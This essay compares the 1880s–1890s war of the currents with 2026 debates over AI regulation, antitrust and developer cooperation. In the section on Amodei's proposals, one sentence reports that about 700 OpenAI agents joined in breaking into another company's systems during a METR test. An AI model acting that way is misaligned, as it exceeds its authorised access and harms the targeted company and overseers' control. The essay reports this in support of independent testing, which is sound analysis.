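In June 1888, New York passed a law replacing hanging with electrocution from the following January. The law did not specify a type of current, and the Medico-Legal Society, an association of doctors and lawyers, took on the technical details. Frederick Peterson, who chaired its committee, had assisted Brown at Columbia. A week after the test on the calves, the society recommended 1,000 to 1,500 volts of AC.

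In a letter to Kennelly of 6 December 1888, Brown wrote that AC executions would make his "fight against its use for house lighting a much easier one". His December circular called AC the "executioner's current" and asked readers to help him get laws passed to keep it out of homes.

The state then hired Brown to supply the generators, and he sought Westinghouse machines. Thomson-Houston obtained three by giving their owners new generators of its own in exchange. Thomson-Houston sold AC equipment itself, so it had no reason to want AC banned, but it stood to benefit if the public associated executions with a competitor's machines. Edison Electric gave Brown $5,000 towards the purchase. In a letter to Edison of 13 May 1889, Brown thanked him for a helpful note to the company's president and reported that he had supplied the state with "Westinghouse execution dynamos".

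The public learned of these dealings on 25 August 1889, when the New York Sun printed 45 letters stolen from Brown's desk. The archive's transcript, filed under *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co, Frank Seymour Hastings to Harold P Brown*, includes Edison's note enclosing a signed testimonial for Brown and Brown's estimate that he needed $7,000 to $8,000 for the execution plants. Hughes adds that Hastings asked Brown to send his literature to Missouri legislators. He considers the letters probably genuine because Brown offered a $500 reward for the thief and acknowledged that the Sun had printed some of the missing papers.

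One of the letters, from Kennelly to Brown on 29 June 1889, offered advice "at Mr. Edison's instance" before a court hearing on whether electrocution was a cruel punishment. Westinghouse was almost certainly paying the expensive lawyer who represented the prisoner, William Kemmler. The lawyer accused Brown of using weak DC and strong AC on his animals. Hughes notes that engineers still lacked good methods for measuring AC power, so the state's witnesses could not fully answer the accusation.

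In December 1888 Brown had denied that he was, or ever had been, employed by Edison or his companies. That may have been literally true, since the letters show introductions, advice and money for equipment, but no salary. Readers of his warnings would still have wanted to know about this help.

Kemmler lost his appeals, and the state executed him with AC in August 1890. Edison had written nine months earlier that AC through any living body meant instantaneous death, but the first shock left Kemmler breathing and the executioners had to give him a second.

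### John Feeks and the wires of New York

By 1889 Manhattan's streets were crowded with overhead wires for telegraphs, telephones, alarms and lights. Failed companies had left many of them hanging, and in bad weather a harmless wire could sag onto a dangerous one. Brown had complained in June 1888 that the insulation on lighting wires was almost useless in rain. He reported that electricians had renamed the usual grade "undertaker's wire". Its trade name was "underwriters' wire", after the fire insurers who accepted it.

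John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, was working among telegraph wires near City Hall on 11 October 1889 when he grabbed one that had touched a high-voltage line blocks away. He died almost at once, and his body hung burning in the wires for most of an hour while thousands of people watched, including several of the city's aldermen.

Edison (1889) answered the public alarm with *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in the November issue of the North American Review. He argued that burying the wires would make matters worse, because insulation decays and a buried high-voltage wire would pass its current to the other wires in the same conduit. He described a fault on his own underground mains at the corner of William and Wall Streets, which had melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above at only 110 volts. He asked readers to imagine the same fault at 2,000 volts,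 and assured them that on his system such faults cost the company money and never endangered the public.

Edison wanted the city to limit voltage as it already limited the pressure in steam boilers, with inspectors to enforce the rule. He suggested a maximum of 600 or 700 volts for DC. He said he could hardly name a safe figure for AC and wished "to prohibit entirely" its use. His own mains never exceeded 220 volts, so neither rule would have affected them. But the DC limit would have affected arc-lighting companies that ran DC at 2,000 volts, so to that extent he was applying a principle and not just attacking AC.

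Westinghouse replied in the next issue. He argued that his system's high voltage stayed in the street and that the current in a customer's house was at a lower voltage than Edison's. He counted 87 deaths in a year from streetcars and gas, against five from electricity. Those totals are weak evidence of relative danger, because far more people came near streetcars and gas than near high-voltage wires. In a satire kept with *Telegram from Samuel Insull to Alfred Ord Tate*, an anonymous writer from Edison's camp pointed out that Westinghouse had declared 1,000 volts of AC survivable in 1888 and was now admitting that his street current could kill.

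In 1890, according to Hughes, Westinghouse proposed his own rule, which would have allowed current into homes only if a transformer separated the house wires from the street mains. Westinghouse said this would reduce fires. Transformers do not work on DC, so the rule would have kept Edison's system out of every home. Each man had identified a real hazard in the other's system and proposed a rule that his own system already met.

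### Counting the deaths

The numbers that the two sides used were not counts of the same thing.

| Source and date | What the figure covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brown's circular, December 1888 | Leakage from AC wires, past year | More than 15 |
| Brown to Edison, October 1889 | All electric lighting, 1886 | 10 |
| Brown to Edison, October 1889 | All electric lighting, 1887 | 19 |
| Brown to Edison, October 1889 | All electric lighting, 1888 | 42 |
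| Edison's article, November 1889 | "Nearly one hundred", type of current not given | About 100 |
| Brown to Edison, November 1889 | AC only, all years | 40 |
| Brown's public claim by 1890 | AC only | 30 |
| Westinghouse's investigation of that claim | Deaths that AC might have caused | 1 |

Edison had asked Brown for the October list, and Brown's letter to him of 22 October 1889 probably explains Edison's figure of "nearly one hundred" deaths. The totals for 1886 to 1888 add up to 71, and Brown enclosed details of another 18 cases, nearly all from the previous four months. Brown blamed AC for only ten of the 18, and for one more he could not say whether the current was alternating or pulsating. The rest involved arc-light circuits or had no current specified. Edison's figure therefore appears to have included many deaths that had nothing to do with AC, and he used it to support claims about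 AC and other currents.

Brown told Edison that the arrival of AC had greatly increased the death rate. He could not show this from his list of deaths, because the number of electric lights of every kind was growing quickly and he had no figure for deaths per mile of wire or per lamp. He thought his list included little more than half of all cases because companies hushed up accidents. He may have been right, but once he had made the subject famous, newspapers were also more likely to report electrical deaths and readers were more likely to send him the clippings.

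Westinghouse's count of one death deserves no more trust than Brown's count of 30, since the investigators worked for Westinghouse. In a letter to Westinghouse of 4 April 1889, Brown said that one of the company's electricians had publicly admitted knowing of at least three men killed by its current. Nobody independent examined all the cases. The evidence indicates that AC killed some people, probably more than Westinghouse acknowledged, and that arc-light circuits carrying other kinds of current also killed many.

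### What the campaign changed

The voltage limits failed. New York did not pass the law that Brown had expected by the autumn of 1888. Brown wrote to Edison on 7 November 1889 that New York City's health department had recommended a limit of 260 volts, but that did not become the rule either. Bills to restrict AC came close to passing in Ohio and Virginia. Edison took part in the Virginia hearings in February 1890. Opponents there reminded legislators that only two of the state's fourteen towns and cities with electricity bought it from Edison's system, so the bill would have disrupted most of the others.

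The city removed the wires instead. It had been trying to make companies bury them since before Brown's first letter, but the companies had delayed it in court. After Feeks died, the courts let the city go ahead, and workmen cut down the AC lines that winter. Many streets stayed dark until spring because the city had not finished the underground conduits. Edison had told the public that burying the wires would not work, though Chicago and most European cities had required it for years.

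Buyers outside New York kept ordering AC. In December 1888, Westinghouse boasted that his company had taken orders for 48,000 lamps in one month, more than the 44,000 that Edison's company reported for central stations in a year. These are his numbers, but they fit later station counts, in which the two main AC sellers were far ahead of Edison by 1891. Some of Edison's own local companies were asking for AC by 1889, and his machine works began to develop it in October 1890.

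The campaign may have slowed AC in particular cities, and it probably made officials take high-voltage wires more seriously. But there is no sign that it affected which current the industry adopted, which matters for premise 1 because the campaign was the most prominent part of the public contest. It also did little for safety, because it drew attention to the type of current when the more urgent problem was bare and badly insulated wire, which written wiring rules later dealt with more effectively.

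### Four questions about a warning

A warning like Edison's raises four separate questions: whether it is true, whether the people making it believe it, who gains if others act on it, and whether the proposed rule fits the hazard. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four. Westinghouse's letter of December 1888 complained that Edison's company was paying Brown and that Brown had applied the current in an unrealistic way, but only the second complaint bears on whether the warning was true.

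Edison was right that AC was more dangerous than DC at the same voltage, but he was wrong to suggest that no AC system could be made safe.

Edison also seems to have believed what he said. In November 1886, before AC had become a serious threat to his business, he predicted in a private letter to Edward Johnson, the company's president, that Westinghouse was sure to kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. In technical notes for Johnson from the same month, catalogued as *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edward Hibberd Johnson*, he calculated that an AC generator could not be more than 70 per cent efficient. He had therefore worked out this figure privately before the company used it against Westinghouse in its 1888 pamphlet. Edison had also objected when his company bought the rights to an AC system, and he kept it from selling the system, which suggests that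 he did not care only about profit.

Edison's company still stood to gain from a voltage limit on AC. The limit was also a poor match for the hazard, because it would have done nothing about pulsating current, which Brown blamed for most of the deaths. Edison's case shows that a warning can be sincere, self-serving and partly true while the rule attached to it is a poor one. Even legislators who were sure of his sincerity would have needed to assess the rule itself.

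### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

AI developers also warn about products they and their competitors sell. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make frontier developers assess their models' risks and let outside evaluators work inside the companies to test the models. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

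David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when he said the company was using fear to get rules that suited it.

The best case for Sacks starts from who gains. A large company can spread the cost of assessments and resident evaluators over billions of dollars in sales, and a small one cannot. Anthropic already has staff from METR working inside it, so the law would ask it to change less than most. A government that can block a training run can also block the one that would have let a challenger overtake the leader. Sacks could add that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. Edison's rivals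 fought his proposals, whereas these companies agreed with each other, and customers have reason to be wary when the leading sellers in a market all want to slow down. (Some subscribers have sued over it.)

The best argument for Amodei is that his rules would bind his own company. Edison's limits did not affect his own mains, but the waiting period would apply first to whichever developer had a much stronger model, which could easily be Anthropic. Its competitors would have two or three months to catch up. If the law covers only frontier developers, a start-up would have no obligations until it became one. Some evidence of Amodei's sincerity also predates the company, as it did for Edison. Amodei co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic.

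The warning has better support than Brown's had. METR's investigators, who did not work for a competitor, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined in breaking into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. The incident shows that a leading developer could lose control of its models' actions, though not that a catastrophe is likely.

Outside testing fits the hazard well because someone other than the interested parties would do the measuring. Brown's experiments on dogs and Westinghouse's investigations both lacked that independence. The waiting period is harder to judge. It would help only if testers could find a serious fault within 60 to 90 days and had the authority to act on it. The rule would also need a definition of "much stronger" that a developer couldn't avoid by releasing its improvements in small steps. Sacks's objection would be strongest if the final text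 exempted whatever Anthropic already does and put the burden on everyone else. Readers can check the bill for this without first deciding what Amodei's motives are.

### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a warning that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers said Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. According to The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

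The facts behind the statement are mostly undisputed. Anthropic dropped the promises, and it is competing to build the most capable models. The best argument for singling it out is that it has built its reputation on safety, which invites scrutiny, and customers, recruits and now investors may rely on that reputation more than they should.

Anthropic has long answered the charge of racing by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that the world is better off if developers who care about safety are among the leaders. On that view, a company that paused alone would lose its influence without reducing the danger. Anthropic can also point to the employee-like access it gave six METR staff in October. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. However, any competitor can use the same argument against pausing alone, and if they all do,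 none of them will pause.

The statement appeared about three weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could hurt it most. That would benefit competitors, as well as signers who want less regulation and dislike Anthropic's lobbying for more. But the organiser sells no rival model, so under the definition used here the statement is not a competitive attack unless a competitor paid for it. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since investors need a warning before they buy.

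The harder problem is that, without a common standard, a reader cannot tell whether the signers mean that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI or Google, less safe than it claims to be, or unsafe in the way that every frontier developer is. Only the first accusation would give a customer a reason to switch. Brown's readers had the same difficulty in 1888, when he warned them about alternating current and they had no independent figures comparing its dangers with those of direct current.

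### Political spending by AI companies and their backers

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation now pay to elect candidates who agree with them. Leading the Future, a political committee, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a single national policy and warns that separate state laws will slow American companies and help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

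Leading the Future's backers have a fair point that fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow, particularly for small companies, and that a badly drafted law could do harm for years. Anthropic also has a fair point that if the only AI money in politics comes from opponents of regulation, legislators will expect supporting regulation to hurt them politically. Each donor would gain commercially from the policy it prefers. Investors in many AI companies benefit from lighter rules, and a developer that already runs extensive safety tests benefits if its competitors must pay for them too.

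The spending is therefore weak evidence about who is right. It can show how much a donor values a policy, but the donor may value it out of conviction, for profit, or both. Voters can reasonably ask to know who paid. They know about these donors because the donors announced themselves or had to be named in public filings. New Yorkers learned that Edison's company was helping Brown only because someone broke into Brown's desk.

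## Merger and shared patents

By 1891 the campaign for voltage limits had failed, and American electrical manufacturers were fighting over patents and prices instead. They had some 60 lawsuits in progress and sold generating plants below cost to keep rivals from winning orders. Popular accounts often date the end of the war of the currents to the merger of Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston in April 1892.

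### Why the two companies merged

Both companies were short of cash because they accepted stocks and bonds as part payment from customers but had to pay for copper and wages in money. Falling prices made this worse. In its report for 1891, which Wise quotes, Edison General Electric blamed increased competition for a drop in profits. The merger took effect on 15 April 1892, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison General Electric Company*.

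Historians disagree about the main motive for the merger. Frederick Fish, a patent lawyer who took part in the negotiations, said it was patents, because anyone who bought a lighting or railway system risked infringing one. Wise objects that the companies could have licensed their patents to each other, as Thomson-Houston and Westinghouse had already done for AC. General Electric said the merger combined the Edison company's expertise in lamps and DC with Thomson-Houston's in arc lights and AC. Wise doubts this too, since by 1891 each company was moving into the other's products. Wise and Carlson both conclude that the financiers mainly wanted to stop price competition.

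Wise is probably right about the motive, but he makes the alternative sound too easy. When General Electric later tried to share patents with Westinghouse, the two companies took years to agree.

J. P. Morgan, whose bank was Edison General Electric's main backer, had great influence over who would run the merged company. Edison General Electric had the famous name and had recently won a court case over its lamp patent. But Thomson-Houston reported a higher return on invested capital, and its president, Charles Coffin, persuaded Morgan that it was the better managed firm. Thomson-Houston's managers took six of the seven top posts, and the merged company dropped Edison's name, becoming General Electric.

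After the merger, Thomson-Houston and Edison together controlled about three quarters of the American electrical business. In early 1891 they had a similar share of the three largest companies' stations, with 871 of 1,194, or 73 per cent.

### What the merger ended and what it left open

After the merger, no major American manufacturer opposed AC. Coffin would sell either current, and Wise compares him to a shoe merchant who doesn't mind whether his customers prefer black or brown.

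But Edison's companies had already been working on AC for a year and a half, so Edison General Electric would probably have sold AC systems even without the merger, though later and perhaps less well, because Thomson-Houston had started several years earlier. There is also little evidence that the financiers were choosing between AC and DC. General Electric's first annual report, issued in January 1893, praised the company's lighting and railway business and did not contain the word "alternating". This weakens premise 1, because the merger seems to have hastened the end of Edison's opposition but was not the reason AC won, as far as this evidence shows.

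The merger also left several technical questions open. Westinghouse built two-phase systems, while General Electric adopted the three-phase system that engineers had used to transmit power from Lauffen to Frankfurt, which eventually became the standard. The companies had not agreed on a frequency either, and replacing DC motors cost their owners just as much as it had before the merger.

### The patent agreement of 1896

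By the mid-1890s neither General Electric nor Westinghouse could sell a complete system without risking a lawsuit from the other. Westinghouse held Tesla's patents on polyphase motors and power transmission. General Electric held important patents on electric railways and another on the rotary converter. The converter turned AC into the DC that street railways and some chemical works needed. Wise reports that Benjamin Lamme had designed improved converters for Westinghouse before the company learned that General Electric owned the patent.

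Talks between General Electric and Westinghouse on sharing patents broke down in April 1895, according to the New York Commercial Bulletin's *The Electric Patent Pool*. The companies agreed in March 1896, after General Electric had won court decisions on its patents for overhead railway wires. *A Joint Use of Patents*, a newspaper report from that month, printed their joint statement. The companies valued General Electric's contribution at 62½ per cent of the combined patents and Westinghouse's at 37½ per cent. Each could use the other's patents, with some exclusions, and would owe a royalty only if it used more than its share.

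Wise's account implies that the two companies measured use by sales. If they had sold $16 million of equipment under the patents in a year, General Electric could have sold $10 million of it and Westinghouse $6 million without either owing anything. Each company appointed two members to a board that managed the patents, and those four chose a fifth. By June the board had settled more than 300 lawsuits, according to a notice headed *General Electric*.

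The agreement let both companies sell AC systems that could also supply DC customers, which probably helped AC to spread. But it came three years after Niagara's developers had chosen AC, so it cannot explain that choice. It also did not require the companies to make compatible equipment.

Sharing patents also hurt smaller competitors. Coffin told the newspaper that the two companies would still compete, but that "prices will doubtless be agreed upon". The board sued the Walker company, which had won a contract for Brooklyn's elevated railway, and the legal pressure led Walker to merge with Westinghouse. William Stanley, the engineer behind the Great Barrington demonstration, now had his own company and offered higher transmission voltages than either of the large firms. Lawsuits from the two firms drove him to merge with General Electric.

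The companies closed the board in 1911, after critics attacked it on antitrust grounds. The economist Mordecai Kurz estimates that without their monopoly, three quarters of American homes could have had electricity within 19 years instead of 30. Wise points out that most other historians regard 30 years as normal or even fast.

### What a merger can do for a standard

A merger can help a standard in three ways:

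- It can remove an opponent, by putting a company that resisted the standard under managers who accept it.
- It can pool the rights that people need in order to use the standard.
- It can put one management in charge, so that a single decision covers what used to be two companies.

The 1892 merger of Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston ended Edison General Electric's opposition to alternating current, which was already weakening. It pooled Edison's lamp patent with Thomson's transformer patents, but Tesla's patents were not shared until 1896. The merger also put both companies under one management, though the new managers were willing to sell either alternating or direct current.

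AI safety practices differ in how much they need any of this.

| Practice | Can one holdout undermine it? | What developers must pool | Does it need one management? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing software | No | Little, if the code is free to use | No |
| Warnings about newly found weaknesses | Only partly, since the others can still warn each other | Confidential information | No |
| Withholding dangerous models | Yes, by releasing a similar model | A common threshold and test | No, if someone can enforce the rule |
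| Stopping a training run that goes wrong | Only if its own run is dangerous | Little | Yes, within each company |

Removing an opponent through a merger would matter most for a rule on withholding dangerous models. But each merger would remove only one holdout, and an American developer is unlikely to be able to buy the Chinese companies that release open-weight models.

Pooling patent rights matters less for AI safety than it did for electricity in 1896, because patents rarely stop one developer from using another's safety test. Secrecy is the harder problem. A patent is already public, and a competitor needs only permission to use it, but a method for getting past a model's safeguards may be secret and dangerous. The developer that found it has to decide whom to tell, and can't take the information back. Developers can agree on terms for sharing such methods by contract, without merging.

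### Mergers among AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta remain separate companies in December 2026. SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, but the deal did not combine two frontier developers with different safety practices. Google merged its Google Brain and DeepMind laboratories into Google DeepMind in 2023, and the merged laboratory published a single safety framework the following year. But Google already owned both laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks without merging.

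Large companies have also hired a smaller developer's staff instead of buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its models. Such a deal can transfer people and technology without the smaller company's safety promises.

The closest parallel to the 1892 merger is the merger with Anthropic that OpenAI's directors discussed in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then on the board, later testified that the proposal would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The talks soon ended, and Altman returned within days. If the companies had merged, one management would have controlled the safety practices of two leading developers, and Altman's dismissal would have affected those practices more than any comparison of them.

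### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something like a merger for the sake of safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

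The clause in OpenAI's charter survived the company's 2025 restructuring, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But OpenAI's April 2026 principles did not repeat the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable reading, although omitting the promise from a new document does not by itself withdraw it.

Even if the promise still holds, OpenAI decides whether a competitor shares its values and how close that competitor is to success. It could also decline by saying it was just as close itself. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could lawfully stop developing models on its own, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to stop competing.

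### Cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum lets developers cooperate while remaining competitors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on how to test models and write safety frameworks. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

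As under the patent agreement, each member of the Forum can use what the others have found. But General Electric and Westinghouse could measure and charge for what each took from the pool, whereas it is much harder to tell whether an AI developer is holding back what it knows about its own models. The Forum also cannot make a member delay a release. It is therefore better suited to warnings and test methods, which members gain from sharing, than to rules that cost them sales.

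### The antitrust limit

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether the companies had good reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts would normally apply this rule to an agreement on how to test AI models. An agreement to delay releasing models is legally riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

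On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now makes Grok. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation.

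The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement existed. Four executives can support the same idea on the same day without promising each other anything. The case would be stronger with evidence that one company delayed a model because the others had promised to do the same.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both could be right if Altman meant work such as comparing tests and Amodei was also thinking of the pace of development. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller sides more with Altman, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work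 than the debate suggests.

The idea had a mixed reception in Washington. Senators had pursued a narrow antitrust exemption earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging".

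In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about joint slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

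One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that poses a problem for the developers. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected that defence. A joint slowdown rests on the similar claim that competition makes the product dangerous. Amodei's proposed law would largely avoid this problem, because the government would impose the waiting period.

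The experts' caution fits what happened in 1896, when Coffin went from sharing patents to agreeing on prices in a single interview. Competitors would have less opportunity to do the same if their agreement covered only test methods and its text were open to outsiders.

### When a strict developer merges with a lax one

Suppose two developers merge, one strict about safety and the other lax, and the owners put the managers with the better accounts in charge, as Morgan did. Each company earns $3 billion a year before paying for safety or accidents. The strict one spends $1 billion a year on safety and has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. The lax one spends $200 million and has a 6 per cent chance. Such an accident would cost either company $20 billion.

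In a year without an accident, the strict company makes $2 billion and the lax one $2.8 billion. Once the average cost of accidents is included, the strict company makes more, $1.8 billion a year against $1.6 billion. But there is an 83 per cent chance that the lax company has had no accident in the past three years. In that case its accounts look better, its managers get to run the merged company, and its lax practice probably survives.

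The strict company's position is weaker still if other people bear some of the harm. If the company responsible pays only half the cost of an accident, average profits are $1.9 billion for the strict company and $2.2 billion for the lax one. Even owners who knew the true risks would then make more money with the lax managers. On these numbers, the strict company earns more only if an accident costs the company responsible more than $16 billion.

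General Electric also inherited financial risk from Thomson-Houston, which had raised cash by guaranteeing its customers' bonds and selling them to investors. This practice had helped produce the returns that impressed Morgan. When a depression began in 1893, many power companies could not pay, and General Electric had to honour the guarantees. It had about $10 million in debts and $1.3 million in cash. Edison General Electric had instead accepted its customers' stock, on more cautious terms, and a Thomson-Houston executive later admitted that these holdings had saved General Electric. The company also needed a rescue from a syndicate that Morgan organised.

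Coffin became more careful after risky practices nearly ruined General Electric, and he built up a reserve of cash. When another depression came in 1907, General Electric was safe, while Westinghouse went into receivership. An AI developer might also learn from a narrow escape, but it would have less reason to change if the accident had harmed other people instead.

A strict safety practice is more likely to survive a merger if the company that follows it is the buyer, or if a law or an important customer requires it. The merger agreement could also give safety staff the power to stop a release, but this would work only if the new owner respected it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published a list of the members. DeepMind later spent years seeking more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021.

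## The Niagara contract and the power of a large buyer

When the merger created General Electric in April 1892, the most closely watched order in the electrical industry had not yet been placed. A group of New York investors, the large buyer in premise 1, planned to draw up to 100,000 horsepower from Niagara Falls and sell some of it in Buffalo, more than 20 miles away. They chose AC only after many engineers had come to favor it, so they deserve less credit for that choice than they usually get in popular histories, which often treat it as the end of the war of the currents. They had more influence over the details, including a frequency that stayed in use for decades.

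### One power station instead of a row of mills

The original plan was to drive mills directly with water, which did not need electricity. In 1886 the engineer Thomas Evershed proposed a canal above the falls, lined with mills. Each mill would have its own water-wheel at the bottom of a shaft about 150 feet deep, and a shared tunnel would carry the used water under the town to the river below the falls. The investors took up the plan in 1889 and formed the Cataract Construction Company to carry it out, with the banker Edward Dean Adams as president.

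Adams changed the plan while touring Europe in the spring of 1890. *Niagara Power* (Adams 1927) reprints the cables he sent home. On 11 May he told his directors that European practice was "far ahead" of American and advised them to put off signing construction contracts. A month later he recommended a single power station and a shorter tunnel. This reduced the digging, but the company now had to get the power from the station to the mills, which nobody had done on anything like this scale. The largest generators Adams could find in use delivered about 1,000 horsepower.

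The candidates were wire ropes, pressurised water, compressed air and electricity. To compare them, Adams set up the International Niagara Commission in London, chaired by the physicist Sir William Thomson (Lord Kelvin from 1892). Adams had suggested Edison as a member, but his directors cabled back "Edison impossible", which could mean either that he was unavailable or that they thought him unsuitable.

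Twenty firms from six countries submitted 17 schemes. The commission rejected three as irregular and judged the other 14 over six days, finishing on 4 February 1891. By Adams's count, compressed-air schemes and electrical schemes won four prizes each. The commission gave no first prize for a complete electrical scheme, and no prize at all for a method of distributing power.

The main American electrical manufacturers stayed out. Wise reports that George Westinghouse said the company was offering $10,000 for information worth $100,000. In 1890 Westinghouse advised using compressed air, so even the man most associated with AC did not think it was ready for Niagara.

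### Kelvin's warnings

One of the competitors who proposed AC was George Forbes, a Scottish engineer. He told his side of the story in a magazine article of September 1895, available as Tesla Universe's *Harnessing Niagara*. His case did not rest only on distance. Lamps, streetcars, flour mills and metal works needed different voltages, and transformers could supply all of them from one system without moving parts. The commission rejected AC. When one of its members broke the news to him in Piccadilly, Forbes answered that AC "will certainly be adopted at Niagara". (That is his own recollection, published after he had turned out to be right.)

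The commission's advice was reasonable at the time. DC had a longer record of driving machinery at a distance. The French engineer Marcel Deprez had sent DC power 35 miles from Creil to Paris in 1886, though only about 45 per cent of it arrived, and his smaller line at Bourganeuf had been running since 1889. AC had driven hardly any motors outside experiments.

Then, in the late summer of 1891, the line from Lauffen to Frankfurt carried AC three times as far as Deprez's line and delivered about three quarters of the power put into it. Two of the commission's engineers went to see it, partly on the Niagara company's behalf. Forbes said that the leading scientific opponent of AC in America admitted the results had changed his mind. Early in 1892 the company's committee accepted that it would need AC and hired Forbes as its consulting electrical engineer.

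Forbes says that Kelvin kept sending the company unsolicited letters and cables to warn it against a "fatal mistake". *Science*, a Time article for the fiftieth anniversary of Edison's lamp, has him calling it a "gigantic mistake".

Accounts differ on when Kelvin changed his mind. Some popular ones credit the Chicago fair of 1893, but Forbes's article makes that unlikely. It dates Kelvin's latest protest to when Forbes's work was "practically completed", and it mentions no change of heart, although Forbes would surely have enjoyed reporting one. The transcribed text dates this protest to November 1891, which cannot be right, because Forbes did not yet have the job. A misread digit would explain the error, since November 1894 fits the rest of his story. Time reports that Kelvin praised Adams's decision when he visited the falls and signed the visitors' book. Kelvin therefore most likely held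 out until the power station was running.

### The Chicago fair

Westinghouse won the contract to light the Chicago world's fair in May 1892. The prices usually quoted are $399,000 for Westinghouse and $554,000 for General Electric, so Westinghouse seems to have won on price. The newly merged General Electric also sold AC, and it exhibited its own three-phase system at the fair. *Ghost In The Machine* (Kellner, 2021), an article on General Electric's own website, puts the number of lamps at about 100,000 and describes the result as a choice of AC over Edison's DC, which makes the contest sound simpler than it was.

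Westinghouse's plant produced two-phase current. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2004) explains that he made the two phases by coupling pairs of ordinary single-phase generators, with their rotors set so that one current peaked a quarter of a cycle after the other. Visitors could see a single kind of AC supply running both lamps and motors on a large scale.

The Cataract company announced on 6 May 1893, five days after the fair opened, that it would use polyphase AC. Its committee had reached that decision in principle more than a year earlier, so the fair's first five days cannot explain it. The fair may have had more effect on who got the contract. By October, Westinghouse had run a large two-phase plant there through a whole summer, and General Electric had nothing comparable to show.

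### What happened in 1893 and what happened in 1895

Tesla Universe's *Westinghouse Apparatus And The Tesla System Adopted At Niagara Falls*, a trade report of 1 November 1893, announces that Westinghouse has the contract for three two-phase generators of 5,000 horsepower each and that work on them has begun. Millard's date of 1895 for the Niagara company's adoption of a plan is therefore too late.

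| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 1892 | The company's committee accepts AC and hires Forbes |
| 6 May 1893 | The company announces that it will use polyphase AC |
| October 1893 | Westinghouse wins the contract for the first three generators |
| April 1895 | A generator produces its first current |
| 30 June 1895 | Power reaches the aluminium works |
| 26 August 1895 | The station begins regular commercial operation |
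| 15 November 1896 | Power reaches Buffalo |

The events of 1895 put the plan into service. *Adams Hydroelectric Generating Plant*, published by Invention and Technology, gives the August date. August is probably the best date for the start of the business, since newspapers had treated the June transmission as a ceremony for invited guests.

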